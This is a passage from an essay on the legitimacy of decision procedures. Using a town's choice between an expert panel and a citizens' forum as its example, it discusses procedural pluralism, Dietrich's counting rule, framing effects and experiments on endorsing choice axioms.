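Another problem with Estlund's requirement is that it applies to itself. It forbids any justification of political power that some qualified people could reject, and his own justification relies on the requirement. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whom Lister discusses, argued that a rule against relying on controversial principles can defeat itself because the rule is controversial too.

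There is nothing inherently wrong with a requirement applying to itself. Estlund compares this to a rule that all rules must be publicly posted, which the authorities can satisfy by posting the rule itself. His requirement similarly passes its own test if all qualified people can accept it, including its definition of who is qualified. If it counted only redheads as qualified, many redheads would think it absurd to ignore everyone else, and their objections would disqualify the requirement.

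A requirement that justifications be acceptable to all qualified people passes its own test only if the qualified group is *insular*, meaning that each member recognises the right of all members, and only members, to reject a justification. A closed religious sect could meet this condition just as well as a group of reasonable citizens. Estlund therefore concludes that the requirement must be true as well as acceptable, including in what it says about who is qualified. The regress then ends with a moral claim whose truth doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance.

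Lister doubts that any plausible group could be insular. He uses diagrams to show this, but an invented example with numbers shows it too. Suppose political views are numbered from 1 to 9, and only 4, 5 and 6 are qualified. If people accept as reasonable only their own view and those next to it, holders of view 4 accept 3, 4 and 5 but leave out 6. If people accept views up to two places away, holders of view 4 accept 6 but also 2 and 3, which are outside the group. To recognise exactly the right group, they would have to accept a view two places away on one side while rejecting the nearest view on the other.

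Estlund's solution is to count people as qualified only if they accept the correct account of who is qualified, so no qualified person can reject it. Lister objects that this makes the acceptance true by definition, so it no longer tests the account. Estlund required his principle to be acceptable as well as true because he wanted to avoid being dogmatic, but the acceptability requirement adds nothing for this part of the principle.

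People can also reasonably disagree about what should happen when a justification fails. Estlund's default is that nobody has authority, but it is not always clear which option this default favours. Lister gives the example of adding a law against domestic assault to one against assault in public. The state then forbids more, but it also stops treating someone who defends a beaten spouse as the attacker. If the residents can't agree on a procedure for the bypass, the council might call leaving the traffic in the town centre "doing nothing", while people who live there might say the council is forcing the traffic on them.

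Lister considers several ways to avoid applying the requirement to itself. One is to apply it only to reasons *for* using state power. The requirement itself would then be exempt, but so would other reasons against using state power. A state could refuse to enforce contracts in order to make people less materialistic, as Socrates suggests in Plato's *Republic*, even if that aim could not justify a new law. Another way is to ask only whether everyone qualified could accept the law, each for their own reasons. Neither those reasons nor the requirement would then need general acceptance.

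Lister thinks the most plausible standard is a weaker one, which he takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. It requires only that the basic values behind a decision be beyond reasonable rejection, and people could disagree about how to apply or weigh them. The acceptability requirement could pass this test as one interpretation of a shared commitment to impartiality. But the weaker standard excludes less. Mill's defenders could argue that extra votes for educated people serve the shared value of good government, and Estlund would have to show that this was not even a plausible interpretation of that value. The panel and the forum would both pass easily, because their supporters all value information and inclusion and disagree only about which matters more.

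## Using several procedures instead of choosing one

If the panel and the forum are both acceptable, the town may not have to choose between them. *Procedural pluralism* is the view that a decision should rest on several procedures rather than one. The town could look for a decision that both procedures support, or for a choice that residents make however the organiser words the question. A pluralist denies the sceptic's assumption that a group must settle on a single procedure, but still has to say which procedures to combine and how.

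### Counting what each person's procedure would yield

In *How to reach legitimate decisions when the procedure is controversial*, Dietrich (2005) assumes that a group's own judgements about procedures should determine how it turns its members' views into a decision. He doesn't defend this assumption, and he mentions the objection that people may not be competent to judge procedures. He asks what follows if a group accepts the assumption but its members disagree about which procedure is right.

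People could vote on procedures, but Dietrich gives several reasons against this. The winning procedure may beat its rivals only narrowly, and so be almost as controversial as they are. People who disagree about procedures are also unlikely to agree on how to choose one, because procedures may outnumber outcomes and are often more complicated.

Under his alternative, the group never chooses a procedure. Each person casts an ordinary ballot and also names the procedure they think is right. Let x be the full set of ballots, f_i the procedure that person i names, and f_i(x) the outcome it yields on those ballots. In Dietrich's technical sense, the legitimacy of an outcome y is

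L(y) = the number of people i for whom f_i(x) = y.

The group adopts the outcome with the highest L(y). Dietrich calls this the *counting rule*.

Suppose 100 people have to choose between a, b and c. Of these, 45 rank the options a, b, c; 30 rank them b, c, a; and 25 rank them c, b, a. Under plurality rule, a wins, but b wins a run-off between a and b by 55 votes to 45. Under the Borda rule, b also wins, with 230 points to 190 for a and 180 for c.

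Suppose also that 40 of the 100 think plurality is the right rule, 35 favour the Borda rule and 25 favour the run-off. If the group elects the most popular rule and then applies it, plurality wins and the outcome is a. Under the counting rule, b wins by 60 to 40, because the Borda rule and the run-off both select it. A vote on procedures would overrule the 60 people who think the right procedure selects b, only because they are split between two procedures that do.

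These 60 people don't have to like b. Someone who ranks a first may still think a run-off is the fair way to decide, and so count towards b. If more than half of the group favour the same procedure, the counting rule always gives that procedure's outcome, so its result can differ from that of a vote on procedures only when no procedure has a majority.

Dietrich proves that the counting rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

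- *Universal domain.* The rule works for any ballots and any procedures that people name, as long as each procedure gives a result on those ballots.
- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who named which procedure.
- *Strict monotonicity.* If an option is winning or tied for first place, and one more person switches to a procedure that yields it, it becomes the only winner.
- *Neutrality.* Only the outcomes that people's procedures yield matter, and the names of those outcomes do not.

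The example shows why no other rule works. Suppose another rule chose a, although b led by 60 to 40. If 20 people whose procedures yield b switch to one that yields a, then a leads by 60 to 40. By strict monotonicity, a is now the only winner. But this is the original situation with a and b exchanged, except for who is in which group, which doesn't matter. By neutrality, b must therefore have been the only winner before the switch, which contradicts the assumption that the rule chose a.

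Neutrality is the most questionable of these conditions. Dietrich imagines three people deciding whether to build two houses, one or none, where each person's procedure yields a different number. The counting rule declares a three-way tie, although one house looks like the natural compromise. He therefore defends the rule only for decisions where it would be wrong to assume that some options are closer together than others, such as an election between candidates.

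The rule also considers only what a procedure would decide, not how. Dietrich accepts that a group of democrats might object to a benevolent dictator who always did what the majority wanted, even though their own procedure would have led to the same decisions.

People can also easily manipulate the rule. If the ballots in the example were public, the 45 people who prefer a to b could all name plurality, and the other 55 could name the Borda rule or the run-off. The count would then be an ordinary vote between a and b. Dietrich suggests asking people about procedures for a whole class of decisions, before they can tell which procedure will help them. He admits that it is unrealistic to expect everyone to have a view about the right procedure, but thinks members of a committee that has discussed the matter are more likely to have one.

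Dietrich's rule is hard to apply to a choice between panels and forums, mainly because it takes the ballots as given. Once the ballots are in, anyone can work out what plurality, the Borda rule and a run-off would each decide. An expert panel's recommendation can't be worked out from the residents' present opinions in the same way, because the panel is supposed to change those opinions. The town would have to hold the panel to find out, and the residents who took part would then bring their new opinions to the forum. The rule can therefore settle a disagreement about how to count votes after a deliberation, but not one about how to deliberate.

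### Choices that hold under every frame

Pluralism about frames is similar. The town asks its question in several ways and relies only on the choices that stay the same. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) developed a version of this for economists who want to judge what is better for a person from that person's own choices when they depend on the frame.

They say that a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y, written x P* y, if the person never chooses y from any menu that also includes x, under any frame on a list the analyst has drawn up. If the person sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, P* doesn't rank the two.

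P* cannot contain a cycle. Suppose somebody unambiguously chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. If they were offered all three, x would rule out y, y would rule out z, and z would rule out x. But they have to choose something, so the cycle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as possible without ever ranking a chosen option below another that was available.

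In the bypass example, a resident unambiguously chooses E over O if they choose the panel (E) whichever question the organiser asks. But the organiser knows only that 65 residents choose E when the question is about information and 45 do when it is about having a say. The organiser could ask everyone both questions and see who switches, but residents might adjust their second answer to fit their first.

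Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to manage with one answer per person. Their method rests on four assumptions, which for the residents are:

1. The question doesn't affect which procedure a resident really prefers.
2. Who gets which question is unrelated to how they would answer, for example because the organiser decides it at random.
3. A resident who would choose the same procedure under both questions prefers that procedure.
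4. Asking about information instead of having a say may move residents towards E, but never away from it.

By assumption 4, the 45 who choose E when the question is about having a say would also choose it when the question is about information. In the same way, the 35 who choose O when the question is about information would choose it under either question. The other 20 follow the frame. Among the 80 whose choice is consistent, the share who prefer E is

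0.45 / (0.45 + 0.35) = 56.25%.

Assumption 4 matters less to this result than one might expect. Suppose 15 residents react the wrong way, choosing O when the question is about information and E when it is about having a say. For the totals to stay the same, only 30 residents can choose E under both questions and only 20 can choose O under both, so E's share of the consistent residents rises to 60%. Goldin and Reck prove the general result that people who react the wrong way make the consistent group look more evenly divided than it is.

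Assumption 3 is riskier. Neither question mentioned cost, so a resident who chose the panel twice might still prefer the forum overall because it is cheaper. Goldin and Reck give the example of people who choose a smaller payment now over a larger one later, whichever is the default. Their consistent choices may still reflect impatience that they would regret.

### The residents who follow the frame

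The 45 to 35 result leaves out the 20 residents whose answers depend on the wording. One could argue that they have no real preference to count. Goldin and Reck allow for this view, noting that it may be best to count only consistent voters when the wording of a referendum affects support and the proposal needs more than a simple majority.

Leaving out voters whose answer depends on the wording can change the result. Suppose a proposal needs two thirds of the vote. Of 100 voters, 56 support it under either wording, 24 oppose it under either wording, and 20 support it under one wording but oppose it under the other. If the organiser gives each wording to half of the voters at random, the expected support is 66%, just short of two thirds. Among the 80 consistent voters, support is 70%, which is enough.

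However, the residents who switch may understand the choice best. On these assumptions, the 80 consistent residents each think one procedure is better on both information and inclusion, or at least answer as if they did. If the other 20 each see merit in both procedures, only they have to weigh information against inclusion, and excluding them leaves the decision to people who see no conflict between the two.

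They could also change the result. If at least 16 of the 20 would prefer the forum after thinking about both considerations, the forum has a majority of all 100 residents. The four assumptions imply only that between 45% and 65% of residents prefer the panel.

Goldin and Reck's pension data show how hard it can be to narrow such a range. A large American health care and insurance firm switched from letting new employees opt in to its pension plan to enrolling them automatically. Participation was 49% under the old policy and 86% under the new one. If the four assumptions hold, 63% of the employees would have made the same choice under both policies, and 78% of these consistent employees preferred to join.

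The estimate for employees who followed the default depends on why they followed it. It is about 71% if they had the same preferences as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay. It falls to 56% in a model where people follow the default because too little is at stake to make an active choice worthwhile. Both estimates are lower than the 78% for consistent employees, so assuming that the 20 residents resemble the other 80 would be risky.

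### Running two procedures side by side

To keep one procedure from affecting the other, the town could divide the residents at random into two groups of 50. One group would follow the panel's rules, with a briefing from experts, and the other would follow the forum's. The town would build the bypass only if both groups supported it.

If the forum and the panel reach the same decision, residents who favour either one can't complain that it would have decided differently. How often the two groups would agree depends on how often different procedures lead similar people to the same conclusion.

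The groups may disagree by chance rather than because their procedures differ. Suppose 60% of the people in a large city would support a bypass after discussing it, whatever rules they followed. A random group of 13 would then have a majority for the bypass about 77% of the time, so two such groups would disagree about 35% of the time even if they followed identical rules. To distinguish the effect of the procedures from chance, the city would need larger groups, or several groups under each procedure.

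But requiring every group to agree makes change much harder. With the same 60% support, two groups would both back the bypass about 59% of the time, and five groups would all back it only about 27% of the time. A city that runs many groups could avoid this by requiring a majority of the groups under each procedure.

The organisers could also look into why the groups disagreed. If the panel saw a noise forecast that the forum didn't, the forum could read it and vote again. That may be sensible, but each exchange of information makes the two procedures more alike, so later agreement is weaker evidence that the result doesn't depend on the procedure.

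If the groups still disagree, the outcome depends on a default. The rule that the town builds only if both groups approve makes "no bypass" the default. The council could instead have had the town build unless both groups object. The two rules differ only when the groups disagree, so by choosing one, the council would in effect settle every disagreement in advance.

One reason to make "no bypass" the default is that the town can still build a road later, but can't easily remove one. This reason doesn't depend on anyone's vote, though residents who live with the traffic may reply that years of traffic can't be undone either. The town could also leave disagreements to the elected council, which already exists, or hold a referendum.

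Germann and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Up*, found that people see a decision as fairer, and are more willing to accept one they dislike, when a mini-public has taken part, but mostly when the authorities follow its recommendation. When two groups disagree, the town has to go against one of them, so it may lose much of this benefit. They also found that people saw a decision as considerably more legitimate if voters made it in a referendum than if parliament did. That favours putting disagreements to a referendum, although somebody would then have to word the ballot.

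### Who chooses the menu, the weights and the frames

A critic can object that using several procedures only moves the choice. Somebody still has to decide which procedures to include, how much weight each one gets, and which frames to test. These choices can affect the result, so the regresses of authority and framing both return.

Dietrich assumes that the group has already agreed on a set of allowed procedures. In the example where b won by 60 to 40, suppose an organiser removed the Borda rule from this set. The 35 people who had named Borda would have to name another procedure. If 11 of them named plurality and the other 24 named the run-off, a would win by 51 to 49.

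Organisers are unlikely to draw up menus of procedures neutrally. *Does party ideology matter in the commissioning of deliberative mini-publics?* (Ramis-Moyano, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found no clear ideological pattern in who first adopted mini-publics in Europe, but did find ideological differences in the designs they adopted. A menu of only the designs that one government likes could give a false impression of agreement, since they might all share the same bias.

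The town could try to avoid listing procedures by asking residents what they want from a procedure. Some social choice theorists have proposed choosing procedures by voting on criteria. In one version, people approve as many criteria as they like, each approval gives a point to every procedure that meets the criterion, and the procedure with the most points wins. Suppose 60 residents approve "well informed", which only the panel meets, and 50 approve "open to everyone", which only the forum meets. The panel wins by 60 points to 50. If the organiser adds "everyone may speak", which 40 residents approve and only the forum meets, the forum wins by 90 to 60.

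Whoever writes the list can therefore help a procedure by listing one of its merits twice. The residents could write their own criteria, but those with longer lists would then give out more points. The residents might also approve criteria that no procedure can meet all at once, as in Arrow's theorem.

The weights are just as open to dispute. Dietrich counts everyone's judgement about procedures equally, but notes that a group could instead rely on the judgements of a committee, which somebody would have to elect. He also leaves out which procedures people consider the worst. He says a group could plausibly use that information in more than one way, so the usual disputes about how to combine people's views would return. The town's two groups of 50 have equal power to block the bypass, even if 90 residents think the forum is the right procedure and only 10 favour the panel.

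The list of frames can matter even more. Suppose the organiser adds a third question, about which procedure costs less. Of the 45 residents who chose the panel both times, 15 choose the forum on this question, while only 2 of the 35 who chose the forum both times choose the panel. That leaves 30 residents who choose the panel on all three questions and 33 who choose the forum, so most of the residents who choose consistently now favour the forum instead of the panel.

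Bernheim and Rangel considered letting people choose which of their own choices should count. They point out that this selection is itself a choice made under particular conditions, so it can add new conflicts but can't remove the old ones. Giving it priority would need a justification, and seeking one in a higher-level choice starts a regress "with no logical stopping point". They also reject following whichever option a person chooses under most frames, because an analyst can always invent more variations of a frame.

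They would instead exclude choices that people made without understanding the options. If someone picks one option after hearing a full description and another after reading only part of it in a dark room, it makes sense to rely on the first choice. This would rule out a ballot question that misdescribed the forum. But residents can fully understand both original questions and still answer them differently.

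### Whether the dependence shrinks

A pluralist can reply that the result still depends on the organiser's choices, but less than before. In the example with 40 supporters of plurality, 35 of the Borda rule and 25 of the run-off, a vote on procedures is very sensitive to framing. If a new wording moved 3 people from plurality to the Borda rule, the Borda rule would win 38 to 37 and the outcome would change from a to b. Under the counting rule, b is already ahead. Changing the outcome would require moving 11 people to plurality, and moving people between the Borda rule and the run-off would make no difference.

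But combining procedures makes the result more stable only when people who favour different procedures happen to be on the same side. Suppose 52 people favour plurality, 24 the Borda rule and 24 the run-off, with the same outcomes as before. A vote on procedures gives a, and a new wording would have to move 15 people from plurality to the Borda rule to change that. The counting rule also gives a, but only by 52 to 48, so moving 3 people would change it.

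A more dependable effect of requiring several procedures to agree is that adding a procedure can block the bypass but can never get it built. An organiser who wants the bypass can therefore gain only by leaving procedures out. The town could prevent this by including any procedure that, say, 20 residents ask for. Opponents of the bypass might then ask for a procedure designed to reject it, so the town would also need fairness standards to exclude sham procedures.

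The same approach works for frames. The town could adopt the panel only if more than half of all 100 residents chose it under every question. Adding a question could then remove the panel's majority but never create one. This rule protects better against the organiser's choices than comparing 45 with 35, but it gives more power to whoever sets the default, because neither procedure would pass and the town would return to its default.

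Pluralism helps less with the regress of authority. If the panel and the forum both support the bypass, a resident who thinks either is the right procedure has less reason to complain, even if nobody authorised the organiser to run both. But both procedures leave out the people in the next village.

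## Whether choices about procedure are less sensitive to framing

A town that runs both a panel and a forum still needs somebody to word its questions about procedure. Who does this would matter less if people's answers about procedure depended less on wording than their answers about outcomes. A vote on procedure would then improve on a direct vote on the bypass even if the regress never ended, because framing would have less effect at each higher level. If framing is as strong at level 2 as at level 1, the vote on procedure only moves influence from whoever words the question about the bypass to whoever words the question about how to decide.

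A weaker framing effect can still decide a close vote. If support for the panel had been 52 under one question and 48 under the other, instead of 65 and 45, the result would still have depended on which question the organiser chose.

It is not obvious whether choices about procedure should be more or less sensitive to framing than choices about particular decisions. Residents may think more calmly about a procedure than about a road past their own garden, because the procedure may govern many decisions they can't foresee. But most of them already have an opinion about the road, while few have compared panels with forums, and people without a settled opinion are usually easier to sway.

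### Judging a method by the example

Some evidence on level 2 comes from research on nudges, which are policies that steer people by changing how options are presented, such as enrolling them in a pension unless they opt out. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the Misplaced Politics of Behavioural Policy Interventions*, found that people liked nudging as a general method less when the example that came with it went against their politics. Without partisan cues, the differences between political camps disappeared.

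People seem to have answered a question about a method as if it were about the method's goal or sponsor. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that support for or opposition to such policies "should not always be taken at face value". The same could easily happen with panels. If one organiser introduced them by describing a panel that approved a wind farm, and another by describing a panel that cut business taxes, the two might get different answers even though the rules were identical.

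It is encouraging that the partisan differences disappeared, because this suggests that a neutral description can remove at least one kind of frame. But a town can't easily supply such a description, because its residents know that the panel or forum will decide about the bypass, and they probably know which councillors support each procedure. The finding also concerns nudges rather than deliberation procedures, and it doesn't show whether the same people would have been any steadier about outcomes.

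People may also deliberately judge a procedure by the outcome they expect from it. In Philadelphia, the small states wanted equal votes, and in Paris each side wanted the voting rule under which it expected to win. Ordinary voters seem to reason similarly. Hannah Werner (2020) found in *If I'll Win It, I Want It* that people were more likely to want a referendum on a policy if they thought most fellow citizens agreed with them.

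Self-interest of this kind makes people less sensitive to the wording of the procedure question. A resident who is sure that the forum will reject the bypass, and who wants it rejected, will choose the forum whatever merits the ballot lists. But self-interest also lets the framing of the outcome affect the choice of procedure. Suppose a leaflet about quieter streets persuades ten residents to support the bypass, and they expect the panel to approve it. They now have a reason to vote for the panel, so the leaflet has changed ten votes on the procedure. If everyone chose procedures purely for their expected results, every framing effect at level 1 would carry over to level 2.

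This connection would weaken if nobody could guess what the panel or the forum would decide, because the leaflet would then give residents no reason to prefer either. But residents would then have to choose on general grounds such as information and inclusion, the same grounds on which the wording of the ballot changed the majority.

### Telling people about the frame

An organiser who can't avoid framing a question might try announcing the frame. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2017) tested this with defaults in *Warning*, using a hypothetical advance directive, a document in which people record the medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say so.

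Hagmann (2014), one of the researchers, describes the design in *Warning*, a talk with the same title. Some participants received a form with answers already ticked in favour of comfort. Others received one ticked in favour of prolonging life as much as possible, even if that meant more pain. Half of each group learned about the defaults before filling in the form, and the other half learned about them afterwards and then filled it in again. The researchers told participants that there were two groups with opposite defaults, so nobody had reason to take the ticked answers as advice.

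The defaults still had an effect, whether the notice came before or after the first attempt. This suggests that an organiser can't solve the problem just by putting a notice at the top of the ballot. That may be partly because knowing about an influence doesn't tell people how far to correct for it. A resident could read that their ballot mentions only information, and that another version mentions only having a say, and still not know how they would have answered the other version.

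The experiment has limits as a guide to voting on procedures. Leaving a ticked box alone takes less effort than changing it, so the box can influence people through inertia in a way that a question's wording does not. The directive was also hypothetical, so participants had less reason to resist the default than someone facing a real decision. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues had earlier tested defaults with 132 seriously ill patients, who were randomly given a form with comfort ticked, life extension ticked or nothing ticked. Most of these patients preferred care aimed at comfort. When there is such a clear majority, a default is less likely to reverse the overall result, even if it changes some individuals' choices.

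Showing people the opposite frame may work better than warning them about the one they were given. The political scientist James Druckman tested this in *Political Preference Formation* (2004), using problems that described the same options as gains or as losses. For example, a programme that would save 200 of 600 people can also be described as one under which 400 die. People who saw only one description tended to be swayed by it. The effect largely disappeared when they also saw the other description, or discussed the problem with people who had seen it. Discussion reduced the effect less reliably when everyone in the group had seen the same description.

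This suggests that the town should hold a discussion before it votes on procedures, and should mix residents who have read different leaflets. However, Druckman's two descriptions mean the same thing, so anyone who sees both can work out that the difference is irrelevant. A resident who sees both of the town's questions still has to weigh the different merits they mention. Druckman's problems were also about outcomes, so we can't infer from his results whether discussion would work as well for procedures.

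### Principles that people accept and then break

Experiments on principles for making choices provide another kind of evidence. Choosing between two gambles is a level-1 choice, but accepting a general rule for such choices is close to level 2, because the rule then determines many individual choices. If people are firmly committed to such rules, they could use them to correct choices that framing has distorted.

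The best-known test case is a puzzle by the French economist Maurice Allais. A lottery has 100 numbered tickets, and people choose between two options. The safe option pays $1 million on every ticket. The risky option pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10, nothing on ticket 11 and $1 million on tickets 12 to 100. Many people take the safe option. In a second version, tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, so the safe option pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11 and the risky one pays $5 million on tickets 1 to 10. Many of the same people now take the risky option.

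This pattern breaks the *sure-thing principle*. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever option a person takes, so according to the principle they shouldn't affect the choice. Someone who chose the safe option in the first version should therefore choose it in the second. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose theory of rational choice includes the principle, broke it when Allais gave him the problem. He later changed one of his answers and wrote that he had "corrected an error", though Allais thought the original answer was not an error.

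In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 people a hypothetical version of the problem. Those who had broken the principle then read an argument for it, those who had followed it read an argument against it, and everyone chose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common response. If these choices were mistakes, reading the argument for the principle did not convince the people who made them.

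Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, reached a more favourable result by asking about principles first. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, considered six axioms, which are basic principles of rational choice. One was transitivity, which says that someone who chooses A over B and B over C should choose A over C. Participants could let each axiom determine a choice for them or make the choice themselves, and their decision could affect how much money they took home.

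About 85% of these decisions favoured the axiom. To check that participants weren't just agreeing with whatever they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would give C to someone who preferred A to B and B to C. Participants accepted these opposites only about 10% of the time.

They then chose between lotteries that the researchers had picked to tempt people into breaking the axioms. They broke axioms 30% of the time when they had endorsed them and 24% of the time when they had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People most often endorsed dominance, the axiom that they should take a lottery if it offers a better chance of winning at least any given amount, but 85% of those who endorsed it broke it at least once.

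Finally, participants saw each axiom they had endorsed beside the choices that violated it. They could change the choices, drop the axiom, do both or leave the conflict unresolved. They changed their choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom and kept their choices in 13%, and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

The two experiments differ in design as well as results. Slovic and Tversky confronted people with someone else's argument, while the Ohio experiment confronted participants with an axiom they had already accepted. People may find it easier to dismiss a stranger's argument than to admit they were wrong to accept an axiom. The Ohio participants also accepted the axioms in the abstract, before they saw a case in which following one might be unattractive.

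### When the endorsement depends on the presentation

Participants in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment saw the axioms alongside absurd rules. The absurd rules may have acted as a frame that increased support for the axioms, because a sensible rule looks better next to an absurd one.

 

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, repeated the experiment in Bonn without the absurd rules. They also called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". Across the four axioms they used, average endorsement was 61%. The drop was much larger for some axioms than for others:

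| Axiom | Endorsement in Ohio | Endorsement in Bonn |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 90% | 83% |
| Transitivity | 83% | 68% |
| Consistency | 85% | 54% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 40% |

Under branch independence, the axiom at issue in Allais's puzzle, if two lotteries share a possible prize, replacing it with another prize in both should not change anyone's choice. Four in five participants in Ohio accepted the axiom, but only two in five in Bonn did.

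Three differences between the Ohio and Bonn studies could each account for part of what looks like a large framing effect at level 2. The participants came from different countries, and the Bonn explanations were more precise. The consistency axiom also differed. In Ohio it said that someone who chose one lottery over another should always do so, while in Bonn it also covered lotteries that offered the same chances of the same prizes in a different arrangement.

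In Bonn, as in Ohio, endorsement didn't predict behaviour. People broke an axiom at least once in 41% of the cases where they had endorsed it and in 39% of those where they had not. But Herweg and colleagues interpreted the violations differently. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the axiom and following it, and as deliberate if the person ended up rejecting the axiom and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fitted either description were deliberate.

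One of their lottery problems shows why someone might deliberately violate even dominance. The first lottery pays €30 on 20 tickets out of 100, €9 on 42 and nothing on 38. The second pays €30 on 20 tickets, €9 on 38 and nothing on 42, so the first is slightly better. But on 20 tickets, the first pays nothing and the second pays €30. Someone who would hate to miss the €30 might accept the second lottery's slightly worse odds to avoid that. Herweg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with smaller prizes, in which 42% of 90 people chose the worse lottery.

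The two studies' figures also count different people. In an invented example, 100 people break an axiom that 60 of them had endorsed. Of these 60, 28 change their choices to fit the axiom, 8 drop the axiom and 24 change neither. Of the 40 who had never endorsed it, 35 go on rejecting and breaking it, and the other 5 are hard to classify. The Ohio method counts only the 60 endorsers and compares the 28 with the 8. The Bonn method counts 28 mistakes and 43 deliberate violations (the 8 plus the 35). The same behaviour can therefore make an axiom look widely accepted or widely rejected, depending on the method.

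### Letting the rule overrule the choice

The Ohio results don't support letting an organiser automatically correct later choices that conflict with a principle people have endorsed. In half of the conflicts, participants kept their original choices, either dropping the axiom or leaving the conflict standing, so automatic correction would have overruled them. Slovic and Tversky's results are even stronger evidence against this, since their participants had heard the argument for the principle and many still preferred to break it.

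The finding that 47% of people changed their choices supports the more modest approach of showing people the conflict and letting them decide what to change. Before counting the votes, the town could show both answers to each resident who chose the panel on one question and the forum on the other, and let them revise either. This would at least separate people who had answered carelessly from those who were torn between two good procedures.

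Even if the torn residents all accept that a choice between two procedures shouldn't depend on which merit the ballot mentions, that principle wouldn't settle which procedure they should choose. It requires their two answers to match, but they can satisfy it by choosing the panel twice or the forum twice. Allais's puzzle has the same feature, since a person can obey the sure-thing principle by taking the safe option both times or the risky option both times. A principle of consistency can therefore reveal that framing has affected someone, but not what they would have chosen otherwise.

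How the conflict is presented may also matter. The Ohio screens told participants that their choices were inconsistent with the rule, which makes the choices sound mistaken. The Bonn screens only reported what the choice assistant would have selected. In a shorter online experiment, Nielsen and Rehbeck found that people who did worse on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions that invite a quick wrong answer, were more likely to change their choices to fit the axiom. Those people may have had more careless errors to correct or been more willing to defer to a rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the finding as only suggestive.

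Unlike participants in these experiments, town residents who agree on a procedure in advance also rely on one another's promise to accept the result. That gives the town a reason to enforce its rules and may justify holding residents to a fair procedure, but it doesn't show that their choice of procedure was less sensitive to framing.

### Framing both questions in one experiment

A direct test would measure how framing affects answers to the outcome question and the procedure question in the same population, then compare the two effects. Each participant would answer one question about the bypass and one about how to decide on it. A computer would randomly and independently choose one of two versions of each question. The level 1 effect is the difference in support for the bypass between the two versions of the first question, and the level 2 effect is the difference in support for the panel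 between the two versions of the second.

The main difficulty is making the frames equally strong. Suppose one version of the bypass question mentioned quiet streets and the other a ruined meadow, while the two versions of the procedure question differed only in the order of the options. A larger effect on the bypass question might then just mean that its frames were stronger. The researchers could use the same devices for both questions, such as the order of the options, a ticked default or the name of a sponsor. They would need to try several, because choices about procedures might be less sensitive than choices about the bypass to one device and more sensitive to another.

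The experiment would also have to be fairly large. If the true effects were 20 points at level 1 and 10 points at level 2, it would need about 1,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The town's 100 residents would be far too few, because with 50 people answering each version, chance alone could easily make the estimate of either effect wrong by 15 points.

Half of the participants should answer the bypass question first, and the other half the procedure question first. Comparing the two halves would show whether the framing of the bypass question affects the choice of procedure. The researchers could also ask which procedure people expect to lead to the bypass being approved. If those who had just read the favourable version of the bypass question were more likely to choose that procedure, self-interest would be a likely explanation. The answers should also have real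 consequences, since people may think harder about a procedure that the town is going to use.

None of the experiments above makes this comparison, and it is unclear whether any other does. The closest is the Bonn study, in which Herweg and colleagues showed the lotteries to different groups as either a grid or mostly text. They found no systematic difference in the choices or the revisions. Endorsement of the axioms, however, differed between the Bonn and Ohio studies by up to 42 points. If framing had less effect at higher levels, one would expect the opposite. But the Bonn groups differed only in the format they saw, within one laboratory, while the two studies differed in their participants and several parts of their design.

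Even a clear finding that choices about procedure are less sensitive to framing would cover only one step of the regress. If framing moved 20% of people at level 1 and 10% at level 2, it might move 5% at level 3, or 10% again. To find out, the researchers would have to add a question about how to word the procedure ballot, a choice that hardly anyone has ever had to make.

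## Whether different procedures lead the same people to different conclusions

Under regress convergence, all the rules available at some level lead to the same outcome, so an organiser's wording of the choice between them can't change that outcome. How much harm framing can do therefore depends on how often different procedures lead the same people to the same conclusion.

This is easy to check for voting rules, but nobody can go through a second deliberation as if the first had never happened.

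### Fourteen people and three voting rules

*Convergent Menus of Social Choice Rules* (2017) credits Suzuki and Horita with the idea of regress convergence. In one of their examples, ten people rank three options a, b, c, and four rank them b, c, a. The group has agreed on a menu of three rules: plurality, the Borda rule and *anti-plurality*. Under anti-plurality, an option gets a point from everyone who doesn't rank it last. The scores are:

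| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 10 | 4 | 0 | a |
| Borda | 34 | 32 | 18 | a |
| Anti-plurality | 10 | 14 | 4 | b |

The rules disagree, so the group votes on which to use. Suzuki and Horita assume that people care only about outcomes. The ten who prefer a to b therefore put anti-plurality last, and the four who prefer b put it first. Everyone is indifferent between plurality and Borda, which both lead to a. Suppose four of the ten put plurality first, the other six put Borda first, and the remaining four people list anti-plurality, plurality, Borda. The scores of the rules are then:

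| Rule used for this vote | Plurality | Borda | Anti-plurality | Rule chosen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 4 | 6 | 4 | Borda | a |
| Borda | 32 | 30 | 22 | Plurality | a |
| Anti-plurality | 14 | 10 | 4 | Plurality | a |

Every rule now leads to outcome *a*, so the group has no reason to argue about which one to use for the vote on rules. None of the three rules chose itself, so a group looking for a self-selective rule would not have found one.

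In this example, anti-plurality loses under all three rules, regardless of the order in which people list plurality and Borda. Under plurality, it has only four first places, while the other two share ten, so one of them must have at least five. Under anti-plurality, it loses because it comes last on ten ballots, and neither of the others can come last on more than four. Under Borda, it gets 22 points and the others share 62, so one of them must get at least 31.

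In effect, the vote on rules has become a vote between a and b, which a wins ten to four. Something similar usually happens when the three rules produce exactly two outcomes between them, though it can take another level if only one rule leads to the outcome the majority prefers.

### Rules that never agree

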